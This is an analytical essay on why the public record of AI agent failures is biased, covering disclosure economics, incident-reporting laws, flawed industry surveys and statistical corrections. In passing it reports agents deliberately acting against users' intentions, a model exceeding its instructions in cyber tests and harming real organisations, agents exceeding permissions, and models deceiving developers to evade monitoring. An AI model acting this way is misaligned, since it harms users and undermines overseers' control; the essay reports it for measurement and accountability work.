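Suppose five vendors sell refund agents, with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A buyer would pay $100,000 a year for an agent that never failed, and $10,000 less for each percentage point of failures. If every vendor is silent, buyers assume the average rate, 3%, and pay $70,000. The 1% vendor can get $90,000 by publishing its rate, so it publishes. Buyers now know that the silent vendors average 3.5% and offer them $65,000. The 2% vendor's agent is worth $80,000, so it publishes as well. The average among the silent vendors rises to 4%,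 which gives the 3% vendor a reason to publish, and then the 4% vendor follows. Only the 5% vendor stays silent, so buyers can infer its rate.

This does not happen with agents, and two later papers help to explain why. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, firms with bad enough news stay silent. Suppose publishing costs $12,000 a year in audits, legal advice and the risk of a lawsuit. The 1% vendor still publishes, because it keeps $78,000 after costs, compared with $70,000 if it stayed silent. The 2% vendor also publishes, because it keeps $68,000 rather than $65,000. The 3% vendor would keep $58,000 by publishing and $60,000 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as do the two worse vendors. Buyers still treat silence as bad news, but they cannot tell the three silent vendors apart.

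Ronald Dye's 1985 paper covers the case in which outsiders cannot tell whether a silent firm has anything to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but five more vendors with the same spread of failure rates have never measured them and cannot prove that they haven't. A silent vendor might now be hiding a bad result or might have no result. The vendors with measured rates of 1%, 2% and 3% publish. The remaining seven average about 3.4%, so buyers pay them about $65,700 each. The vendors with measured rates of 4% and 5% would get less than that by publishing, so they stay silent.

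| Measured failure rate | Value to a buyer | Publishing is free | Publishing costs $12,000 | Half of vendors have no figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $90,000 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| 2% | $80,000 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| 3% | $70,000 | Publishes | Silent | Publishes |
| 4% | $60,000 | Publishes | Silent | Silent |
| 5% | $50,000 | Silent, but obvious | Silent | Silent |
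| Average of published rates | | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2% |

The true average is 3% in every column. When publishing is costly, the published rates average half that, even though each one is accurate.

Dye's explanation seems especially relevant to agents because many companies don't know whether their agents have failed. Developers can't see how most of their customers' sessions turn out, and few deployers check. Even a company that searches may miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan behind the July disclosure overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of three incidents, although there had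 been at least four.

The example also suggests why a vendor might prefer not to measure its rate. When half of the vendors haven't measured theirs, a vendor that does can expect to earn about $8,600 more a year, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. If measurement costs more than that, including the risk that a plaintiff obtains the result, the vendor is better off not measuring.

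Real buyers are also less sceptical than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that people who received no information did not assume the worst as much as they should have, at least until they had repeated feedback. Buyers of agents get little such feedback. They also have no standard definition of a failure, so a vendor with a mediocre agent can publish a flattering number instead of staying silent. For example, OpenAI could have reported 5 errors in 100 prompts instead of 13 by using a stricter definition of an error.

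Amir and colleagues estimated that managers disclose a cyberattack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened, which fits the idea of a disclosure threshold. Outsiders have no way to suspect most agent failures.

### What an outside reviewer can add

An outsider with access can reduce Dye's problem by stating whether anything is missing, even if readers cannot see the missing evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. In its later study of research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them.

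Withheld evidence can also change a reviewer's conclusions. In August 2026 Anthropic completed a risk report and published a redacted version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one review of one document, but the error was in the direction the theory predicts.

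The review needed permission from Anthropic, which could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions. Reviews that a company blocks are unlikely to become public, so the published ones may be a favourable sample too.

### Who publishes anyway

METR's list of incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions gives a good idea of who discloses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 incidents, from these sources:

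| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR had an AI agent search public documents for incidents and kept only those described in enough detail. All 24 public incidents come from two developers, with seven times as many from Anthropic as from OpenAI and none from Google or Meta. Thirteen come from the system card for a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.) The length of Anthropic's system cards explains these differences much better than how often each company's agents misbehave, because a company that gives vague accounts of incidents, or none, will seem to have well-behaved agents.

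The two anonymous incidents are weak evidence that some companies will share more if nobody can connect the failure to them. Confidential reporting schemes in other industries rely on the same principle.

METR's list is also much less likely to include an agent that erased the evidence of its actions. This calls for care in interpreting METR's finding that none of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from logs, and its conclusion that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. METR acknowledges that there may be far more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

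The list also includes no disclosures from deployers such as banks, retailers or hospitals. Developers have reasons to publish that most deployers lack. Amodei, in a reply to critics that Mowshowitz quotes, describes a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible behaviour raises the standard for the whole industry. Publishing failures can also win the trust of researchers, regulators and customers who care about safety, and it lets the company give its own account first. A retailer competes on prices and delivery times, so it gains little from a reputation for disclosing its agent's refund errors.

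Public bodies and nonprofits have less to lose from disclosing agent failures. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during cybersecurity tests and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Few disclosures of agent failures give both the number of failures and the total number of runs. The 21% applies only to those tests, in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

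METR (2026) also disclosed its own security incidents because it thought others could learn from them. Attackers stole a key to its AI services in March and probed its systems in May. METR published its account at the end of August, after an investigation with security consultants. Even a willing organization may need months to disclose an incident, so recent failures are always likely to be under-represented.

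### What the law requires

Laws could require firms to report failures despite these incentives, but existing laws cover few agent failures, and most reports made under them go to officials in confidence.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No publication required |
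| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | No publication required |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office |

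Article 55 is the European rule most relevant to agents now, because it covers the models that most agents run on. The Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it applies to the developers of these models but not to the companies that deploy them. The duty to report therefore falls on developers, who often can't see what the agent did. If a retailer's agent caused a serious incident, the developer might learn of it from news reports.

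Article 73 does apply to deployers, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A refund agent would not normally be one of them. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Few reports under Article 73 are likely before then. Article 73 reports will go to different authorities from the Article 55 reports, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets. They add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

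The American laws are narrower. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report deaths or injuries that follow from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and harm from catastrophic risks. The law defines catastrophic risks as those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. They normally have 15 days to report under SB 53, and will have 72 hours under the RAISE Act for similarly serious events.

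Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Wei and Heim also count China in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Companies there must report illegal content produced by generative AI, but that rule would not cover a failure such as a deleted database.

A broader duty would not necessarily produce honest reports. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and concluded that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability. People who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes to the body that imposes it. The AI Office has to do both jobs, since it receives the serious incident reports and is now questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about failures they disclosed.

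There are no official counts yet. The Commission appears to have published no total, and California's first summary is not due until January 2027. The number in that summary will probably be very small. The incidents with Operator's eggs, the PocketOS database and the refund that was $100 short would all fall outside the law's definition.

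## Why do case studies and industry surveys give such different pictures?

There are no official counts of how agents perform at work, so people often turn to published case studies and industry surveys. Nearly every project in the case studies succeeds, while surveys report that 95% of AI pilots fail, or that almost nine in ten organisations have had a security incident involving an agent. The results differ mostly because the sources count different things, such as projects, pilots or organisations, and none of them counts sessions.

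### Ten write-ups from a hundred pilots

Suppose 100 companies each run a pilot, a small trial of an agent. Thirty companies put the agent into regular use, and the other 70 abandon it. Ten of the 30 successes become case studies. Someone who reads all ten sees no failures, although 70% of the pilots failed. Reading more case studies would not help, because even write-ups of all 30 successes would show no failures.

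Survivorship bias also affects the session failure rate, though probably less. Suppose the agents in the ten write-ups fail in 2% of sessions, the other 20 production agents in 4%, and the 70 abandoned agents in 15%. The average across all 100 agents is 11.5%, nearly six times the rate in the write-ups. But abandoned pilots don't run for long. If each of them ran 1,000 sessions and each production agent ran 100,000, the failure rate across all sessions would be 3.6%. Most of the difference between that and 2% comes from the 20 production agents that nobody wrote about.

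Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, studied 51 AI projects at 41 organisations, about a fifth of them involving agents. They chose only projects that staff had relied on for at least three months and that had produced measurable benefits, so all 51 are successes. They disclose this and do not claim to show how common success is.

They also asked every interviewee about earlier failures, and 61% of the projects, or about 31, had followed at least one failed attempt. If no two projects followed the same failed attempt, there were at least 82 attempts, of which no more than 62% succeeded. Even 62% is too high, because it leaves out companies that failed and gave up.

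Some conclusions in case studies can't be tested without failed projects for comparison. For example, Pereira and colleagues report that security was not a "project killer" in any of their cases, but a project that security requirements had killed would not have qualified for the study.

### Eighty-six deployed agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* is a more careful study. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and six with a pilot. They found the teams by snowball sampling, starting with contacts at large technology companies and working outwards to other kinds of organisation. They also ran an online survey, advertised at a Berkeley summit and an industry meetup, in an online course, and on networks such as LinkedIn and Discord. Of 306 valid responses, they kept the 86 that concerned an agent in production or a pilot.

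Pan and colleagues acknowledge the resulting participation bias. Company policy determined which teams could accept an interview, and survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers ask readers to treat the findings as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". Nobody knows how many people saw the survey but didn't respond, so there is no response rate to show how selective the sample is.

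Dropping 220 responses makes sense in a study of deployed agents, but the filter would also have excluded any team that had shut its agent down. One of the main findings is that 68% of the deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This is good evidence that many builders limit their agents' autonomy, and the interviewees said they do so for reliability. It does not show that the limit helps keep an agent in use, because abandoned agents may have been limited just as often.

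Every question was optional, so the sample for an individual question can be much smaller than 86. The finding that 74% of deployed agents rely on people to check their output comes from 31 responses. Even if those were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from roughly 57% to 86%.

### The 95% that failed

In August 2025, a much gloomier study drew far more attention. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT NANDA, states in its executive summary that 95% of organisations get zero return from generative AI. NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab, develops infrastructure for AI agents. The press mostly reported that 95% of AI pilots fail, and technology shares fell sharply that week, according to Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*.

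The researchers worked from January to June 2025. Ramel (2025) reports that they held 52 interviews, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Fortune (2025), whose article made the study famous, instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

The 95% appears to come from figures on AI tools that companies build or buy for a specific task. Of every 100 organisations, 60 had evaluated such a tool, 20 had piloted one, and 5 had successfully put one into production. The 95 supposed failures include 80 organisations that never ran a pilot. Wiblin, of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, pointed out in 2026 that a quarter of the organisations that did run one succeeded.

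The definition of success was also demanding. A tool succeeded only if users or executives said that it had caused a marked and sustained improvement in productivity or in profit and loss. A tool that broke even or helped a little would count as a failure, so failure did not necessarily mean "zero return". *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes the Wharton professor Kevin Werbach making this point. Slow projects would also have counted as failures, because the observation period was only six months. *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure* (Penn, 2025) quotes this limitation from the study itself. But Wiblin goes too far in concluding that a quarter of custom AI applications rapidly turn a profit, because an executive's remark about productivity was enough for a tool to count as a success, whatever it had cost.

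The percentages are based on small numbers. If they are shares of the 52 organisations interviewed, about ten ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 1% to 16% among all organisations interviewed and 7% to 65% among those that ran a pilot. MIT NANDA calls the figures "directionally accurate" and warns that sample sizes varied.

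The study also has a conflict of interest. It concludes that companies need AI systems that remember and learn, and it names NANDA's own technology as part of the answer. Wiblin adds that all four authors work on agent technology. They may well be right about what companies need, but Werbach had good reason to ask them to publish the full data.

Raynovich's own evidence against the 95% failure rate is weak. His company, Futuriom, has a database of more than 130 case studies in which businesses reported gains from AI. He admits that the database is skewed towards successes but still concludes that a 95% failure rate is impossible. If 95% of projects failed, 130 successes would require only 2,600 attempts, and companies have surely made more than that.

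Two months after the NANDA study, a Wharton report found that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. The two results could both be nearly true, although *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) presents them as a contradiction. Suppose 100 companies each run ten pilots. In 75 of the companies, one pilot succeeds and earns more than all ten cost, and in the other 25, every pilot fails. Then 75% of companies have a positive return and 92.5% of pilots fail.

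Neither figure measures how often agents fail, because both studies cover generative AI in general and a company may drop a tool that works. In the NANDA study, the barrier participants reported most often was resistance to adopting new tools.

### From about 30% to 88%

Five 2026 surveys asked people whether their organisation had had an AI or agent incident in the past year. Sprinto's *AI Governance trends, 2026* (2026) reported the lowest figure, just over 30%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, ran two of the five and announced them in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). Gravitee (2026) and AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reported the highest figures.

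| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinto | Sprinto | 103 US security leaders | A "major" AI-related security incident | Over 30% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, autumn 2025 | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An agent-related incident | 65% |
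| Gravitee | Gravitee | 750 technology executives | A security or privacy incident related to an agent, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| AvePoint | AvePoint | 750 people responsible for data or AI | Any of seven kinds of "breach" due to agents | 88.4% |

All five sponsors sell products for securing or managing AI, so they benefit from alarming results. That is a reason to distrust all five surveys, but it doesn't explain why Sprinto's figure is so much lower than the others. Differences in what the surveys counted explain more of the gap. Sprinto asked only about major incidents, although it included any kind of AI and incidents that began with employees using unapproved tools. Gravitee included incidents that respondents only suspected. Gravitee's 88% could also come from either of two groups, the 750 executives mentioned in its press release or the 919 participants that Shadow AI Watch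 describes as a separate group in the same report.

AvePoint's seven kinds of breach range from leaks of confidential data to logs too poor to support an investigation. Few people would call poor logs a breach, though they are a problem. A list also reminds respondents of events they might not have mentioned if asked a single general question. The research firm that ran the survey drew about a third of the respondents from each of healthcare, finance and government, so the result may not apply to other industries.

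The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys are the easiest to compare, because the same nonprofit questioned similar professionals a few months apart. The share of organisations reporting an incident was 47% in the first survey and 65% in the second, a gap too large to be chance. If the rise were real, at least a third of the organisations with no incident would have had their first within about four months. That is possible, since agent use was growing quickly, but differences in wording are a more likely explanation. The first press release refers to security incidents and the second to agent-related incidents in general, and each sponsor helped write its own questionnaire. The people who chose to answer may also have differed.

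Wording can produce large differences even within one survey. Security Boulevard's *99% of Organizations Got Hit by a SaaS or AI Security Incident* (2026) describes a survey of 500 US heads of security in which 99.4% reported an incident involving either AI or online business software, but only about a third reported one involving agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes another survey in which 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. This figure appears to combine the 29% that suffered measurable harm with the 36% that caught the problem in time, so a vendor could advertise either 65% or 29% from the same answers.

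The periods covered also differ. Kroll, a risk consultancy, reports that 76% of organisations had a security incident involving AI applications or models, but that figure covers two years.

Later descriptions can inflate the figures further. In the autumn survey, 53% of respondents said agents exceeded their permissions occasionally or sometimes, and 8% said agents never did. Zenity's chief executive then described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone who had not answered "never". *AI Agent Incidents*, from Kiteworks, another security vendor, calls the 65% from the January survey an "incident rate", although it is the share of respondents who reported at least one incident.

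### Two incidents in a million sessions

The share of organisations with at least one incident depends heavily on how much they use their agents. If an organisation runs *n* sessions a year and each has an independent chance *q* of causing an incident, the chance of getting through the year without one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

An agent that runs a million sessions a year, with 2.1 incidents per million sessions, has an 88% chance of at least one incident that year. Agents that avoid incidents in 99.9998% of sessions could therefore produce the same headline figure as Gravitee's survey.

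Solving the formula for the incident rate gives approximately −ln(1 − P)/*n*. The table shows the rate that would produce each survey result, in incidents per million sessions, assuming that every organisation runs the same number of sessions.

| Organisations with an incident | 1,000 sessions a year | 100,000 sessions a year | 1 million sessions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 360 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
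| 47% | 630 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 65% | 1,050 | 10.5 | 1.05 |
| 88% | 2,120 | 21 | 2.1 |

The lowest and highest survey results correspond to rates per session that differ only sixfold. None of the five headline figures includes the number of sessions, which can change the rate a thousandfold.

Real incidents are not independent, either. One faulty update or stolen password can ruin many sessions at once. If each incident affects 500 sessions, an organisation with 2.1 incidents in a million sessions has about 1,050 bad sessions, or 0.1%, and the survey result is still 88%. Without the assumption of independence, the survey result barely narrows down the rate. Among organisations with a million sessions each, 88% is compatible with any rate from 0.88 bad sessions per million, if each affected organisation had just one, to 88% of all sessions, if every session at those organisations went wrong.

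Larger organisations will look worse in a survey that counts organisations with at least one incident, even if their agents are just as safe. At 2.1 incidents per million sessions, a firm with 10,000 sessions a year has a 2% chance of an incident, while a firm with 10 million is almost certain to have one. Growth in use has the same effect. If a firm with a million sessions a year quadruples its use and its rate per session halves, its chance of at least one incident rises from 88% to over 98%. A yearly survey would then show more organisations with incidents even though each session had become safer.

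These surveys also leave out most ordinary failures. An agent that refunds the wrong amount in 2% of sessions might never cause anything a head of security would call an incident.

### What a reader can still use

Case studies are most useful for showing what it took to make a system work. At a logistics company in Pereira and colleagues' study, staff first had to clear out redundant invoice templates. Experts then reviewed thousands of the AI system's outputs, on top of their normal jobs, and explained every mistake. Another company could use that account to plan its own checking, but not to learn how many similar projects failed. A buyer shown ten success stories could ask the vendor how many customers started a pilot and how many still use the agent.

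Interviews can reveal where failures are likely to go unnoticed. One team in Pan and colleagues' study built an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The team learns of the agent's mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting longer for approval. Anyone measuring such an agent's failure rate would need to follow its cases long enough to see those consequences.

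Comparisons within a survey are more informative than its headline figure, because all respondents answered the same question. In Kroll's survey, 89% of organisations with very low cybersecurity maturity reported an AI incident, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Mature organisations should be better at noticing incidents, so the real gap may be wider. But the comparison does not show that maturity prevents incidents, since the two groups may use AI differently.

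The surveys are also good evidence that the public record is missing a great deal. In the Cloud Security Alliance's autumn survey, 47% of 445 respondents, or about 209 people, said their organisations had had a security incident involving an agent within a year. The Agent Incident Registry has only 202 records of real attacks and safety failures worldwide over more than four years. Some respondents may share an employer, and people who had had an incident may have been keener to answer. But even if nine in ten of the incidents were too minor to catalogue, about 21 would remain from just 445 respondents, and many thousands of organisations use agents.

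## Which corrections can be applied to the existing record?

Researchers in other fields have developed four methods for correcting incomplete records that might help with agent failures: reweighting by stratum, capture-recapture, worst-case bounds and under-reporting multipliers. None can produce a reliable failure rate from the data that were public in 2026. Worst-case bounds are the most useful because they show how much of a result comes from the data and how much from assumptions.

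### Reweighting by stratum

If a sample contains too much of one kind of agent use, such as coding, and too little of another, such as customer service, an analyst can calculate the failure rate in each subgroup, or *stratum*, multiply it by that stratum's true share of agent use, and add up the results. Statisticians call this *post-stratification* because they sort the data into strata after the data are collected.

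corrected rate = sum over all strata of (true share of use × observed failure rate)

Suppose a researcher gets the logs of 1,000 agent sessions, mostly from software companies.

| Stratum | Observed failure rate | Share of sample | True share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2% | 80% | 40% |
| Customer service | 6% | 10% | 35% |
| Other work | 4% | 10% | 25% |

The sample's overall failure rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.6%. Using the true shares raises the estimate by half, to 0.4 × 2% + 0.35 × 6% + 0.25 × 4% = 3.9%, without examining any more sessions.

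The corrected figure is less precise because more than half of it now depends on only 100 sampled customer service sessions, six of which failed. The margin of error roughly doubles, from about 1 percentage point either way to about 1.9.

The researcher also has to know each stratum's true share. Coding makes up about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's data, but under the assumptions used earlier it could be as little as 8% of sessions. If the other two strata keep their relative sizes, the corrected rate is 3.6% with coding at 50% and 4.9% with coding at 8%. The share of sessions is the right one here because the failure rates are per session.

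Even with perfect shares, reweighting does not help if the sampled sessions in a stratum differ from the rest of it. Such a difference is very likely with agents, because firms that share their logs are probably more confident in their agents than firms that don't. Suppose the firms in the sample handle a fifth of all customer service sessions, and agents at the other firms fail 12% of the time. The true failure rate is then 10.8% for customer service and 5.6% overall. Reweighting cannot reveal the difference between firms, because it uses the sampled firms to represent the others.

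Reweighting can make an estimate worse. If the customer service firms had mainly kept logs of sessions that led to complaints, the true rate in that stratum might be 2% instead of 6%. The true overall rate would then be 2.5%, close to the uncorrected estimate of 2.6% and far below the corrected estimate of 3.9%.

The public catalogues leave out successful sessions, so they contain no failure rates to reweight. Kumar and colleagues could reweight only the share of their records with realized harm, which they did by giving every autonomy group the same mix of disclosure classes. They used the mix in their own catalogue because nobody knows the mix among all agent failures, and they point out that disclosure had already shaped the catalogue's mix.

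### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists do the same with overlapping lists of patients. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that used the method for cancer and tuberculosis. The simplest version, called the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, needs two lists:

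estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number on both lists

Suppose list A has 200 agent incidents, list B has 150, and 60 appear on both. List A therefore contains 40% of the incidents on list B. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. The two lists together have 290 distinct incidents, so 210 would be on neither. Allowing for chance error, the 95% interval for the total is about 420 to 580.

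The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. This is clearly false for agent failures, because a famous case such as the Replit deletion will be on almost any list, while an obscure one may be on none. Suppose 50 of the 60 shared incidents are so famous that every list includes them. Without those 50, list A has 150 incidents, list B has 100, and they share 10. The same calculation then gives 1,500 obscure incidents. Adding back the 50 famous ones brings the total to 1,550, more than three times the original estimate.

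Some incidents can never become public, perhaps because a contract forbids disclosure or nobody noticed the failure. If there were another 5,000 of these, the lists would still have 200 and 150 entries with 60 in common, and the estimate would still be 500. The method can therefore estimate only the number of incidents that had some chance of being on a list. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that the duplicates they merged cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

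Matching errors can instead push the estimate up. If an analyst fails to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents to compare them with companies' financial filings. They told the language model that grouped the records to keep two apart when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but it would probably make a capture-recapture estimate from the same groupings too high.

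Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. The existing lists share too many sources for the method to work well. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both consist mainly of reports from news and trade media. Mengesha and colleagues think the sources of the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably overlap substantially, too. Allmendinger and colleagues began their merge by joining records that cited the same article. Two databases' listings of an incident are not independent if their editors or software picked up the same Guardian story.

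Published totals from merged databases don't show how much the databases overlap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,331 AI incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The three counts add up to the total because the team excluded duplicates. That is correct for counting distinct incidents, but capture-recapture needs the duplicates.

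The closest precedent is *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026), which combined 279,485 aviation accidents and incidents from 128 source codes. Kolomiiets planned to use capture-recapture with two global compilations, the Aviation Safety Network and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, to estimate how many events were missing. He dropped the estimate because the corpus already included records from both, so the comparison would have measured part of the corpus against itself. The Agent Incident Registry has the same problem with the AI Incident Database, which was one of its sources.

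With three or more lists, statisticians can use models that allow for some dependence between them. Kolomiiets points out that these models help only when the lists are really separate, and that they don't make a list independent of a corpus that contains it. They also can't account for incidents that could never appear on any list.

A list from a different kind of source would be much better, but companies' public filings do not look promising. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with filings made before and after them, and the companies had reported fewer than 2% of those incidents. Confidential reports to regulators might be more independent of news coverage, but outsiders cannot see them.

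### Worst-case bounds

The gap in surveys is simpler, since it comes from people who did not answer. Survey organisations usually weight the answers they have, which assumes that nonrespondents in each group resemble respondents. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls this kind of assumption implausible for voluntary surveys. The alternative is to assume nothing about the missing answers and calculate the lowest and highest results they allow.

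lowest possible share = response rate × share of respondents reporting a failure

highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

Suppose a survey goes to 100 firms, 30 answer, and six of those (20%) report an agent failure. The true share among all 100 firms could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 70 firms that did not answer had a failure, to 76%, if all of them did. The width of this range, 70 percentage points, equals the share of firms that did not answer.

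A bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. If 10,000 firms received the survey and 3,000 answered, the range would still run from 6% to 76%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses this difference between not having enough data and not having the right data. A higher response rate would narrow the range. If 90 of the 100 firms answered and 20% of them reported a failure, it would run from 18% to 28%.

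The statistician William Cochran considered such bounds in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski took up the idea in 1989, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) dates the formal theory from that work. Economists call the result *partial identification*, because the data narrow the answer without settling it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that the worst-case range is the narrowest valid one without further information or assumptions.

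An analyst can narrow the range by adding assumptions, and the table shows what each one contributes.

| Assumption about the 70 silent firms | True share of firms with a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 76% |
| They had failures at least as often as the firms that answered | 20% to 76% |
| They had failures at most as often | 6% to 20% |
| They had failures between half and twice as often | 13% to 34% |
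| 40 of them never saw the survey, for reasons unrelated to failures | 10% to 60% |
| They had failures exactly as often | 20% |

The fifth row adapts a method from *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which concerns HIV in Malawi. Some people's test results were missing because of careless data collection or because they had moved away, reasons the study treats as unrelated to HIV status. If 40 firms are missing for similar reasons, the other 60 represent all 100. Six of those 60 reported a failure, 24 reported none and 30 declined to answer, so the true share of firms with a failure is between 10% (6 of 60) and 60% (36 of 60).

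It is hard to choose between the second and third rows for agents. Firms that have had a failure have good reasons to keep quiet, which supports the second row, but an executive who has just dealt with an incident may be more interested in a survey about incidents, which supports the third. The two assumptions lead to ranges that meet only at 20%, so choosing one without good evidence largely determines the result. The fourth row seems more reasonable, though "half" and "twice" are guesses, and a reader who finds them too narrow can substitute other numbers.

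All of these ranges assume that the firms answered correctly. A "yes" is more trustworthy than a "no" because firms often don't notice agent failures. If any of the 24 firms that reported no failure could be wrong, the worst-case range becomes 6% to 100%.

The method also requires a response rate, which some surveys of agents, such as Pan and colleagues', lack. Suppose the 445 respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's autumn survey were a tenth of the people who received it. Since 47% of respondents reported an incident, the share of all recipients who would have reported one could be anywhere from 4.7% to 94.7%.

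Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying Manski's bounds to incident databases to study how automation affects harm. They note that the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows, but do not calculate them. The bounds would be almost useless for estimating the share of sessions that fail. If agents worldwide had run a billion sessions while the registry collected its 202 real attacks and safety failures, the worst-case bounds would be 0.00002% and nearly 100%.

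Bounds can still be informative when the gap is small. Kumar and colleagues found it debatable in 113 of their records whether the agent itself had taken the action. Of the records they labelled as agent actions, 33% involved realized harm. They then reassigned the debatable records to make this share as low as possible, then as high as possible, and got a range of 27% to 42%. The range accounts only for disagreement about how to label published records, not for unpublished failures.

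### Under-reporting multipliers

Sometimes an analyst has both reports and a full review for a small part of the population. Comparing the two shows how many failures occur for each one reported, and the analyst can apply that ratio elsewhere.

multiplier = failures found by full review ÷ failures reported

estimated failures elsewhere = reports elsewhere × multiplier

Suppose a retailer checks all 10,000 of its agent's refund sessions in a month and finds 200 failures, 10 of which customers had reported. That is 20 failures for every report. Another retailer that has received 50 reports but has not done a review can multiply those by 20 to estimate that its agent failed about 1,000 times.

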